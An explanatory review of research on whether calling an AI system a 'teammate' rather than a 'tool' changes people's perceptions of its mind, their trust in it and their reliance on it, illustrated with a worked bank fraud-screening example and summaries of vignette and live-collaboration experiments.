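# Effects of Presenting AI as a Teammate on Trust and Reliance

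## What do teammate framing, trust and calibration mean?

Teammate framing means presenting an automated or AI system to its users as a partner, colleague or team member. A maker or employer can do this through what they call the system, by giving it a human name and voice, or through its role in the work. Tool framing presents the same system as an instrument that a person uses. Armed forces now call uncrewed jets wingmen, and companies introduce AI agents to their staff as new colleagues. Advocates expect such language to help people cooperate with increasingly capable systems, while critics fear that it hides the systems' limitations.

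Suppose a bank buys a program to screen payments for fraud. The program recommends releasing or holding each payment, and a clerk decides. One branch manager tells the staff that the bank has installed a new screening tool. Another tells them that Sam is joining the fraud team and will go through the payments with them. The software is identical in both branches and makes the same mistakes. If the clerks in the second branch follow the program's recommendations more readily, the bank gets different decisions from the same software. Whether the bank gains or loses from the teammate introduction depends on how often the program is right and whether the clerks still catch its mistakes.

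### Where team language came from

The idea of machines as team members is older than chatbots. *Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 1991), a NASA study, examined software that manages equipment faults in aerospace systems as they happen and recommended how to design it. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students worked on a desert-survival puzzle with a computer that offered advice. Calling the student and computer the "blue team" had no effect, but students who were told they would receive the same evaluation as the computer felt part of a team and adopted more of its suggestions.

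Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, asked what a machine would have to do to be called a team player. In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) described how people who act jointly enter an agreement, often unspoken, to work toward shared goals and to warn one another before they drop out. They can also predict and redirect one another's actions, and they maintain a body of shared knowledge. Flight-deck automation often fell short of this. For example, it could compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew, who then learned of the problem only when the automation neared its limits and might take over too late. Klein and colleagues judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into such an agreement, and they imagined future machines as team members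 only in the sense that a young child or a novice can be. They used "team player" as a standard for designers to meet. Teammate framing uses similar words to present a system to its users, and the person who chooses those words need not hold the system to that standard.

By 2021 the field had a new name, human–autonomy teaming. The paper *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) described a shift from studying human–automation interaction to studying people working with machines that can direct some of their own actions. It contrasted an autopilot, which a pilot sets much as one picks a floor in a lift, with an uncrewed wingman, which the pilot must believe will come to his aid. Lyons and colleagues argued that reliance on the wingman draws on habits of cooperation that people evolved for dealing with other people.

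Definitions of teaming still differ over how much of that social side they include. The scoping review *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves the word for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, with some social bonding. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) requires only that people and AI agents work interdependently toward shared objectives, and states that regarding an AI as a prospective teammate does not imply humanlike agency. The manager who introduces Sam may mean only this kind of shared work, but the clerks may well think a social bond is implied too.

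### Label, cue and role

The second manager's introduction combines a label, anthropomorphic cues and a role, which a careful experiment would vary one at a time. The label is the word "teammate" or "tool". Anthropomorphic cues are humanlike features, such as the name Sam, a face, a voice or speech in the first person. The role is the work the system does, whether it advises the clerk, checks the clerk's decisions afterwards or holds payments on its own authority. Each can change without the others, so a bank could call a program a tool and still let it freeze accounts without asking anyone.

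Role presentation is the role that others give a system when they introduce it, whereas role perception is the role the user believes it has. Lyons and colleagues even argue that the line between automation and autonomy depends on how the user perceives the system, because both are algorithms underneath.

*Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Yan, 2026) similarly distinguishes the humanlike cues a designer assigns, a system's physical resemblance to a person, and the human qualities users attribute to it. In one of its six studies, 180 participants in China read about either "Archie", an intelligent collaboration partner, or "HAP", a collaboration tool. On a 100-point scale of how human the AI seemed, Archie averaged 58 and HAP 49. Ratings within each group varied much more than that nine-point gap (the standard deviations were about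 23), so the description did not reliably determine how human the AI seemed to a given person. Another of the studies changed the name, first-person speech and job description together, so any difference it found can't be attributed to one of them alone.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the most influential account of trust in machines, applies research on trust between people to automation. It defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter, since a clerk who could verify every recommendation instantly and without effort would not need trust.

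Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, using a sequence from social psychology: beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. A clerk who believes that a program caught most of last year's frauds may therefore trust it and intend to follow it, but still not do so. An operator may trust an automated system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. People may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

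Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what people do, and the two are only partly correlated. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between how much people said they relied on the AI and how much they followed its advice.

Compliance is the narrower behaviour of acting when an aid signals or recommends action. A clerk who holds a payment because the program flagged it is complying. If the clerk never looks at the payments the program passes, they are relying on it by doing nothing, which is easy to overlook.

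Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, links overreliance especially to cases where the person cannot tell whether the advice is correct. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for roughly these two kinds of failure. In one of their examples of misuse, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the aircraft. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

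### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability. If a clerk trusts a program that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time, the clerk's trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A clerk whose trust is highly specific might trust the program on card payments, doubt it on foreign transfers, and watch it more closely in the week after an update.

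Someone can accept a system's recommendations as often as the system is right and still choose badly which ones to accept. If the program is right 80% of the time and a clerk accepts a random 80% of its recommendations, the clerk is right on 68% of payments, compared with 80% from accepting everything. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates how widely a person's accuracy can vary at a given level of reliance. With an AI that is right two-thirds of the time, a person who follows two-thirds of its recommendations could be right every time, if all the rejected recommendations were wrong, or only a third of the time, if they were all right. The range narrows as reliance rises above the AI's accuracy, and at 100% reliance the person is exactly as accurate as the AI.

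Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, want to extend the idea of calibration to machines that work as assistants or coworkers. The original model dealt with machinery that had no social side, such as a robotic arm on an assembly line. It based trust on performance (how well the machine does the job), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Lucas and colleagues observe that people tend to assume a good purpose before they have any experience with the machine, and keep assuming it even when the developers had selfish motives. This matters for team language because calling a machine a teammate makes a claim about whose side it is on but gives no information about its error rate.

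### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

To judge reliance case by case, a researcher has to know which recommendations were right. The main measures are then the rate of overreliance, which is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and the rate of underreliance, which is the share of right advice that they reject. An ideal user would score 0% on both.

An overall score can hide whether people got better at accepting correct advice or at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode the AI 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. That difference is well within chance, so there is no sign that the explanations helped participants catch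 errors.

Cruder measures, which ignore whether the AI's advice was correct, are common. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported agreement, the share of decisions that match the AI's advice, and eight reported switching, the share of first answers that people changed after seeing the advice. Agreement also includes decisions that people would have made without the AI, such as when a clerk holds a payment on the program's advice but would have held it anyway. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants answer before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward.

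That procedure allows a stricter pair of measures, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines. Both use only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right. When the AI is right, the person should switch, and relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of those cases in which they do. When the person is right, they should keep their answer, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of those cases in which they do. Both measures equal 1 for someone who relies perfectly.

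### A worked example

Back at the bank, suppose (the numbers are invented) that clerks who know the program as a tool accept 90% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. Clerks who know it as Sam accept 96% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Each payment has two options, so a clerk who rejects wrong advice lands on the correct decision and a clerk who rejects right advice lands on the mistaken one. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of right advice accepted and *b* the share of wrong advice accepted, then:

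agreement = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

Suppose the program gives the right recommendation on 80% of 1,000 payments, so 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The clerks with a tool accept 720 of the right recommendations and reject 100 of the wrong ones, so they decide 820 payments correctly. The clerks who work with Sam accept 768 and reject 40, so they decide 808 correctly. They accept 48 more right recommendations than the clerks with a tool, but also 60 more wrong ones. If the program is right 95% of the time and both groups accept and reject at the same rates as before, the clerks who work with Sam accept 57 more right recommendations and only 15 more wrong ones.

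| Program is right | Framing | Agreement with program | Correct decisions | Correct if clerks always followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Tool | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| 80% | Teammate | 92.8% | 80.8% | 80% |
| 95% | Tool | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| 95% | Teammate | 95.2% | 92.2% | 95% |

(Agreement and accuracy coincide in the tool rows only because those clerks accept exactly half of the wrong advice.)

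Teammate framing adds 6 points to the acceptance of right advice and 30 points to the acceptance of wrong advice, so it breaks even when right advice is five times as common as wrong advice. This happens when the aid is right about 83% of the time. The bank does better to introduce a less accurate aid as a tool and a more accurate one as Sam. More reliance is not good or bad in itself, so a study that reports only that people followed the "teammate" more often has not shown whether the label helped them.

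The break-even point depends on the chosen figures. A label that raised only the acceptance of wrong advice would do harm at any level of reliability, and one that raised only the acceptance of right advice would always help. The calculation also gives every mistake equal weight, but a bank would not weigh a missed fraud the same as a delayed salary.

In the 95% rows, clerks in both branches do worse than the program alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet Sam's colleagues accept 80% of its wrong advice, which is heavy overreliance by the usual definition. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace such contradictions to that definition, which counts every accepted wrong recommendation as overreliance, even when the person had good reason to expect the AI to be right. They instead define reliance as the probability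 that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the level that a perfectly rational user with the same information would choose. They then divide any shortfall in results into a loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and a loss from following it on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss.

Teammate framing could add to either part, by making clerks more compliant across the board or by making them worse at judging which recommendations to question, and the remedies would differ. Guo and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI more often than was optimal, but this reduced their performance very little. Misjudging which of its answers to accept reduced it far more.

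## What does the word "teammate" make people believe about a machine?

When the second branch manager announces that Sam is joining the fraud team, the clerks may draw conclusions about what kind of thing Sam is. Psychologists call this mind perception, which means attributing mental capacities to something, whether or not it has them. They usually divide these capacities into agency (planning, deciding, pursuing goals) and conscious experience (feeling pain, pleasure or concern). A clerk might believe that Sam thinks ahead but feels nothing. Neither belief is the same as thinking Sam is accurate. For example, people can depend on a grammar checker without thinking that it wants anything.

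Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, argue that the word "teammate" prompts this kind of attribution. They start from research showing that small changes in wording alter how people see one another. Group members listen more to a newcomer who shares the group's name, or even carries a matching pen. They also look at how scholars define a teammate. One definition includes an AI only if it can make some decisions with little or no human oversight, which is a matter of agency. Others require signs of motivation or warmth, which are closer to conscious experience. Scholars who deny that AI can be a teammate object that it has no needs of its own and cannot be vulnerable. Both camps assume that a teammate must have a mind, so people who hear a machine called a teammate may assume that it has one.

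### Teammate, support or tool

Harris-Watson and colleagues tested the idea in two vignette studies, experiments in which people read about a situation and say how they would react. In one, 485 American undergraduates read that a newcomer was joining their team. The text described the newcomer as either a person or an AI, and called it either a "teammate" or a "support". The researchers avoided "tool" because it doesn't suit a human colleague. On a seven-point scale, students rated the person at 5.87 for agency and the AI at 4.52. The gap was much wider for conscious experience, at 5.91 against 2.65.

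The label made no difference to how students saw the human newcomer. Students rated the AI slightly higher on agency, the capacity to plan and decide, when it was called a teammate (4.68) than when it was called a support (4.35), but the difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = .062). Ratings of its conscious experience were 2.73 as a teammate and 2.56 as a support, a difference that could easily be chance, and students who read about an AI "teammate" still thought it was nothing like a person.

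The other experiment compared "teammate" with "tool", the choice managers more often face, and the newcomer was always an AI. Its 505 students credited the AI with more agency and more conscious experience when it was called a teammate. Those who credited it with more agency also thought it more reliable and competent (cognitive trust), and the label added 0.15 points to this trust through agency. Those who credited it with more conscious experience had a stronger sense that it cared about them (affective trust), and the label added 0.13 points to this trust through conscious experience.

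### Two paths in opposite directions

The results for acceptance were more complicated. Harris-Watson and colleagues measured three aspects of it: how useful the students thought the AI would be, how easy they thought it would be to interact with, and whether they intended to interact with it. They then ran a path analysis, a set of linked regressions that separates the label's effect through an intermediate variable from the rest of its effect.

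Take intent to interact. One regression estimates how far the word "teammate" raises perceived agency compared with "tool". Another estimates how much intent rises with each extra point of perceived agency among students who read the same label. Multiplying the two figures gives the indirect effect, which was +0.13. The second regression also estimates how much intent differs between the labels among students who perceived the same amount of agency. That is the direct effect, and it was −0.35. Put together:

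total effect = (label → agency) × (agency → intent) + direct effect

In the experiment with "support", the label raised agency by 0.33 and had an indirect effect on intent of 0.15, so each extra point of agency went with roughly 0.45 points more intent. In the experiment with "tool", all three measures of acceptance followed the same pattern, with a positive effect through agency and a larger negative effect that did not go through agency.

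| Effect of "teammate" rather than "tool" on | Through perceived agency | Direct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intent to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

(The model also had a route through conscious experience, which the last column leaves out, so the sums are approximate.)

If the two paths had been the same size, +0.35 and −0.35, students who read "teammate" would have been as willing, on average, as those who read "tool", and a researcher comparing only the averages would have concluded that the label does nothing. Statisticians call opposing paths like these inconsistent mediation. The real results showed some sign of this cancellation, since the label had no significant correlation with two of the three measures before the researchers accounted for mind perception. But the negative path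 was about three to five times the size of the positive one, so the paths did not fully cancel, and "teammate" is unlikely to have made these students more willing overall to work with the AI.

The total effect is more trustworthy than its split into direct and indirect parts. The researchers randomly assigned the label each student read, so a difference between the group averages can be attributed to the label. Perceived agency was not randomly assigned. Students reported it in the same questionnaire as their intentions, and a student who likes AI in general will probably rate it highly on both. In that case, part of the link between agency and intent is just general liking, and the estimated effect through agency, +0.13, is too high. Since the total stays the same, the direct effect must be too negative by the same amount. If the effect through agency were really only +0.03, the direct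 effect would shrink from −0.35 to −0.25.

Comparing students who perceived equal agency also has a subtler problem. Someone who read "tool" and still rated the AI at 5 for agency was probably more disposed to see minds in machines than someone who gave the same rating after reading "teammate". The estimated direct effect of the label therefore also includes the effect of that difference in disposition.

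The direct effect does not identify a cause either, because it is whatever the measured routes don't explain. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that the label may make people feel threatened or insecure about their jobs, but they measured neither feeling, and the negative direct effects did not appear consistently in their other studies. Attention and comprehension checks also removed close to half of the recruits in each experiment (391 of 876, and 445 of 950). If one label led more people to fail those checks than the other, the remaining groups were no longer quite comparable. The students also judged an AI from a short description, and the researchers think framing effects may be largest in that setting.

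### Employees who already see a teammate

Harris-Watson and colleagues also surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week, four-fifths of whom used it several times a week or more. Each employee picked one AI, for example the one they used most, and rated how much they saw it as a tool, a support and a teammate. The survey measured how employees perceived the AI's role, whereas the student experiments manipulated how that role was presented.

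Employees who saw their AI as a teammate credited it with more agency and more conscious experience. They also tended to be more accepting of the AI on every measure. Those who perceived more agency found the AI more useful, easier to use and more dependable. Affective trust was associated with perceived conscious experience but not with perceived agency.

Employees may well call an AI a teammate because they have already accepted it, rather than accept it because of the label. An employee whose AI saves her two hours a day may call it a teammate because it is useful. Someone who has found it unreliable will probably call it something else, or stop using it and so not qualify for the survey. Asking people about the AI they use most also favours systems they have already accepted. A manager who announces that Sam is a teammate gives the clerks the word without the months of good experience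 that may have led the surveyed employees to use it. That may be why the word went with acceptance among the employees but not among the students.

### Companions on video

People who already know chatbots might be harder to sway than students who read a paragraph about an imaginary system and have little else to judge it by. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions.

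The videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how models learn from data. Their central parts differed, each based on one of three levels at which the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought a complex system could be explained. The machine video covered the mechanics of generating text, the tool video covered the tasks that models suit, and the companion video presented models as possible social partners with intentions of their own. A companion isn't quite a teammate, since it need not share any work, but the contrast with a tool is similar.

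Participants then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. On a seven-point scale, the companion group rated cognitive capacities 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and emotional capacities 2.15, compared with 1.62. Ratings of bodily capacities averaged about 1.1 in every group. The differences remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers had inferred more than the narrator told them.

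Attributing more of a mind to the models did not lead to more trust in them. On a single seven-point question about trust in the models' outputs, the tool group averaged 4.77 and the companion group 4.31, with the other groups in between. People who watched the tool or machine video were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted than people who watched no video.

That experiment did not measure reliance, but a follow-up with 604 new participants nine months later did. They watched the same videos (or none), then answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. Each question came with a prepared answer attributed to a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction in the explanation. Chen and colleagues counted agreement with Theta's answers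 as reliance, which is one of the cruder ways to measure it.

The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities but did not change reliance. Agreement was 76.6% after the companion video, 74.4% after the tool video, 75.1% after the machine video and 75.8% with no video, and these differences are well within chance. Framing affected reliance only when Theta contradicted itself. Participants overall followed 62% of its self-contradictory answers and 85% of its coherent ones, while the machine group followed 57% of the self-contradictory answers. These answers were right as often as the coherent ones, so rejecting more of them did not by itself make anyone more accurate. Chen and colleagues' interpretation that machine language encourages healthy scepticism is therefore reasonable up to a point.

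Beliefs were weakly connected to reliance. People who credited language models with more cognitive capacities tended to follow Theta more, and each extra point on the cognitive scale multiplied the odds of agreeing with it by about 1.18. Beliefs about emotional capacities made no detectable difference. Chen and colleagues note that this agrees with *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), which also separated beliefs about intelligence from beliefs about experience. The companion video had raised cognitive scores by roughly half a point, which corresponds to one or two percentage points more agreement. With 150 people in each group, the estimates were uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the label on reliance in this kind of task, but it could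 not have detected a small effect working through beliefs.

Answering eight questions with Theta, an unreliable assistant, also weakened the beliefs people had just formed from a video. In the companion group, people who rated the models' cognitive capacities before working with Theta gave them 5.83 on average, and those who rated them afterwards gave 5.41. The tool group showed a similar drop, from 5.33 to 4.79. Clerks who work with Sam every day will have far more evidence than eight questions to weigh against the manager's introduction.

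### Betrayal and threat

Seeing more agency in an AI may not make people trust it more, and may even make them trust it less. Vanneste and Puranam's *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency* proposes three ways that perceived agency affects trust. First, people think a more agentic AI is more capable, and so more trustworthy. Second, they base their trust more on the AI itself and less on whoever designed it. Third, people dislike being betrayed, apart from whatever they lose by it, and only something that could have chosen otherwise seems able to betray them. The more agency they see in an AI, the worse they expect to feel if it lets them down, which can cancel or outweigh the trust it gains by seeming capable.

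A bank clerk who misses a fraud because of a faulty screening tool may be annoyed with the supplier. If the tool is presented as a teammate called Sam, the clerk may feel let down by Sam, and the possibility of being let down could make the clerk warier from the start.

Economists have studied betrayal aversion in trust games, where one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who may share the gains or keep them. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review, describes an experiment by Aimone and colleagues in which people played 41 rounds against human partners and 41 in which a computer decided at random. A real person received the partner's share either way, so generosity could not explain a difference. People trusted the computer 63% of the time and the humans 49%. Men accounted for the gap, however, and the review also cites contrary evidence from Fetchenhauer and Dunning, who compared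 a trust game with an equivalent lottery. Because the computer in Aimone's game chose at random, the experiment did not test whether the small increase in perceived agency that a label adds would make a machine seem capable of betrayal.

The effect of the label "teammate" depends largely on whether betrayal requires intent. According to *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, some researchers reserve the word "betrayal" for someone who means to profit at another's expense, while others hold that an object can betray its owner, as when an airbag causes the kind of harm it should prevent. If intent is necessary, then calling a program a teammate could lead people to resent it in a way they wouldn't resent a tool. If it isn't, the screening tool can betray the clerks just as Sam can, and the label should matter less.

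Suspicion may have a similar effect before anything goes wrong. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents When They Make Unreasonably Generous Offers* (2025) examines the hidden drawbacks people imagine when a human or a robot offers them a small or large discount. The more hidden costs participants suspected, the less they trusted whoever made the offer (a substantial standardised coefficient of −0.53). The agent's perceived autonomy did not predict trust once the model included suspicion. This suggests that doubts about an agent's motives reduce trust more than its autonomy itself does, though distrust could equally have prompted the suspicions.

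People may also feel threatened, as Harris-Watson and colleagues proposed. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four vignette experiments with 2,702 American adults about a fictional assistant named Corion. Some participants read that Corion could switch itself on and had dropped its calculations to read about the wind, while others read that it could not do such things. The autonomous version made AI in general seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy. The difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale in the smallest experiment and smaller in the largest. Describing Corion as able to feel had no consistent effect on perceived harm. The experiments did not measure trust.

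Their description also changed how people saw the AI far more than any job title did. It raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100, whereas calling an AI a teammate instead of a support changed ratings of its agency by a third of a point out of seven. If such a large change in perceived autonomy adds only a little fear, a general fear of independent machines probably explains little of the −0.35 among the students. A better candidate is a more personal worry, such as that an AI "teammate" is there to replace its colleagues. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, a profile of her research, Harris-Watson warns that employees may "feel like the organization is devaluing them". The students had no job at stake in the scenario and seem unlikely to feel that, so the reaction could be stronger in a real workplace.

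Setting may also change how people respond to agency. Harris-Watson and colleagues contrast their results with a study in which retirement-home residents were more likely to use a robot when they saw less agency in it. For offices, they suggest intermediate words such as "support" or "assistant", which might raise perceived agency a little without the drawbacks of "teammate". This compromise is plausible, but neither of their experiments compared "support" with "tool", so they have yet to show that the milder word has any advantage.

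## Do people rate a system as more trustworthy when it is called a teammate?

The students in Harris-Watson's study judged an AI from a short description and never worked with it. In *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate*, by Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025), 778 people worked online with a commercially available language model. Each person worked with the model in real time, and the two depended on each other's contributions. The researchers introduced the model to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate. The teammate group reported more trust in the model and talked to it in a more positive tone.

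This experiment is good evidence that the teammate label raised trust, and it comes much closer than a written scenario to the way people use AI at work. It is weaker evidence that the label raised trust by an amount a manager would notice, because even a small effect reaches statistical significance in a sample that large. If the two groups were equal in size, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation would have been enough. That is roughly a tenth of a point on a five-point trust scale with a typical standard deviation of about 0.8.

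The model was equally capable under both labels, so its abilities cannot explain why one group trusted it more. At least one group's trust was poorly calibrated, unless the friendlier messages led the model to give better answers, which would justify part of the extra trust.

In a Purdue University profile from January 2026, a month after the experiment appeared in print, Harris-Watson said that organisations calling AI a teammate probably expect better cooperation and coordination, but "research has not shown that yet". Her view is compatible with the experiment, since a person can trust a teammate more and speak to it more warmly without getting more done.

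### Before anyone has worked with it

In an earlier paper, *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates* (2024), Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues ran two studies of how people react to an AI before they start working with it. The studies varied what people learned about the AI's identity, its share of the work and its capabilities. In the first, presenting the AI as a tool instead of a teammate slightly improved people's sense of job security and their readiness to adopt it. People accepted an AI that took equal responsibility for a task, but they generally felt less secure in their jobs the more responsibility it had.

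In the second study, people objected less to a larger role for the AI when they heard that coworkers vouched for its capabilities, or when their own past experience gave them evidence of these. A manager who wants clerks to accept Sam may therefore do better to have a colleague from another branch describe what Sam caught last month than to choose a job title for it.

The lower trust that Chen and colleagues found after their companion video also counts against team language.

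### When the label does not take hold

A label can affect trust through the AI's perceived role only if it changes how people see that role. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Working With AI* and found that the label had not changed the role people thought the AI had. They asked volunteers in Germany to imagine a working day in recruitment or research. Of the 217 people left after exclusions, 150 had read about an AI, presented as either a tool or a teammate, and the others had read about a human assistant.

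Besides calling the AI a teammate, the teammate version described it as communicating and working interdependently with the person, while the tool version described a more mechanical kind of help. Readers of the two versions still rated the AI similarly. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the average rating was 30.6 among people who read the teammate version and 27.7 among those who read the tool version. On separate five-point scales, the teammate group rated the AI 2.68 as a teammate and 4.48 as a tool, and the tool group rated it 2.56 and 4.57. All of these differences are well within what chance could produce.

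With 150 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect that might have shown up among Flathmann's 778. The estimates are uncertain enough that the teammate description could have raised the teammate rating by as much as 0.4 points, about half a standard deviation, without the researchers detecting it.

The more people rated the AI as a teammate, the more they trusted it (a correlation of .60), but how much they saw it as a tool was unrelated to trust (−.01). The descriptions had barely changed anyone's view of the AI's role, so, as with the surveyed employees, people may have seen the AI as a teammate because they already trusted it.

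The questionnaires also overlap. The trust scale included an item on whether the AI was acting in the person's best interests, and the teammate scale included one on whether the person and the AI formed "a social unit". People who feel warmly about AI will tend to agree with both. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their main outcome, team cohesion, which correlated so strongly with the teammate rating (.80) that the two scales may measure nearly the same thing.

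Hoffmann and colleagues offer several reasons why the descriptions failed. The teammate version left out emotion, which some definitions of a teammate include. Reading about a situation may also affect people less than living through it. And people may already be convinced that an AI can't be a real teammate, and so interpret small departures from that expectation to fit it. The study's method can't show whether an employer's choice of role matters, so Hoffmann and colleagues do not conclude that it is irrelevant. They describe their hypotheses as exploratory because the study began as a university seminar and they settled on the present analysis after the original one showed little or no effect.

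### AI teammates and human teammates

Another group of experiments keeps the team setting constant and tests whether people trust an AI teammate as much as a human in the same position. These experiments cannot show whether people trust an AI more when it is called a "teammate" rather than a "tool".

In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) asked 127 people, three-quarters of them students, to imagine being the marketing expert on a five-person team organising a book release and an author's tour at a publishing company. Some weeks into the scenario, the team's data analyst moved to another project, and participants read the replacement's online profile. The profile described the replacement as either a "data analyst AI agent" or a "data analyst", and listed the same skills in both versions.

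Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy than a human with an identical CV, at 3.75 out of 5 compared with 4.02. Their trust in the competence of the two (cognitive trust) was nearly equal, but their trust that the other cared (affective trust) was 0.44 points lower for the AI, or about half a standard deviation.

Georganta and Ulfert also found no differences in behaviour, though their measure could hardly have detected any. Participants chose how the team should divide its tasks and respond to a change of plan, with options ranging from leaving it to the supervisor (low trust) to deciding together (high trust). The average score was 0.58 out of 4, so most people chose low-trust options whoever the new analyst was. Someone who trusts the analyst may also still want the supervisor to allocate the work.

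Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, ran a more realistic test in which people worked together by text chat. In the first of two experiments, 247 pairs of students in Germany chose features for a fitness app, first for one group of users and then for another. One student played the designer and the other the software developer, and each had information the other needed. In just under half of the pairs, the researchers told the designer that the developer was an AI. The developer was still a student, a method known as the Wizard of Oz, because no system at the time could hold a natural conversation. All the developers practised the same rules for writing messages, so that "AI" and human developers would sound alike.

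The designers trusted an "AI" developer less, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Their judgement of how trustworthy the developer was accounted for about half of that gap. The designers also identified less with a pair that included an AI, but those pairs made equally good decisions.

The second experiment used 106 teams of three, with a marketing expert as the third member and one person again playing the AI in some teams. It found no reliable difference in trust. Results for all three settings are below, on the same five-point scale.

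| Setting | Kind of trust | In an AI | In a human | Difference beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined team | Cognitive | 4.24 | 4.28 | No |
| Imagined team | Affective | 3.58 | 4.02 | Yes |
| Pairs in live chat | Cognitive | 3.95 | 4.25 | Yes |
| Pairs in live chat | Affective | 3.40 | 3.51 | No |
| Threes in live chat | Cognitive | 3.93 | 3.95 | No |
| Threes in live chat | Affective | 3.21 | 3.44 | No |

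The imagined team and the live pairs produced opposite results about which kind of trust an AI lacks. In the imagined team, readers had no reason to doubt the AI's competence, since its profile matched the human's. In the live pairs, designers saw the developer's work and thought less of it when they believed an AI had produced it. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that people may expect more of an AI than of a human and judge it more harshly when it disappoints them. The affective gap in the pairs may have been small because the message rules told everyone to stick to the facts and avoid emotion, so human developers had little chance to seem caring either.

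Georganta and Ulfert wonder whether distrust of the AI fades as more humans join the team. The cognitive ratings fit that idea, since the gap almost vanished in the larger teams, but the affective gap was about twice as wide in teams of three as in pairs (0.23 points against 0.11). With so few teams, the researchers could not distinguish this difference from chance.

Student developers who played the AI also trusted their partners less than those who played a human (3.57 compared with 3.85), even though all of their partners were human and nobody had told them otherwise. Believing that a teammate is an AI therefore can't fully explain the lower trust. Designers may have written more curtly to a partner they took for a machine, and the developers may have noticed. Pretending to be a machine may also have been alienating in itself.

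In an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2023) had people solve chess puzzles and design trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs, with an AI teammate. Some participants believed the teammate was another person. People accepted its decisions more often when they knew it was an AI. The teammate's performance affected how well the two did together, but its supposed identity did not. Zhang and colleagues take these results as a reason not to pass AI off as human.

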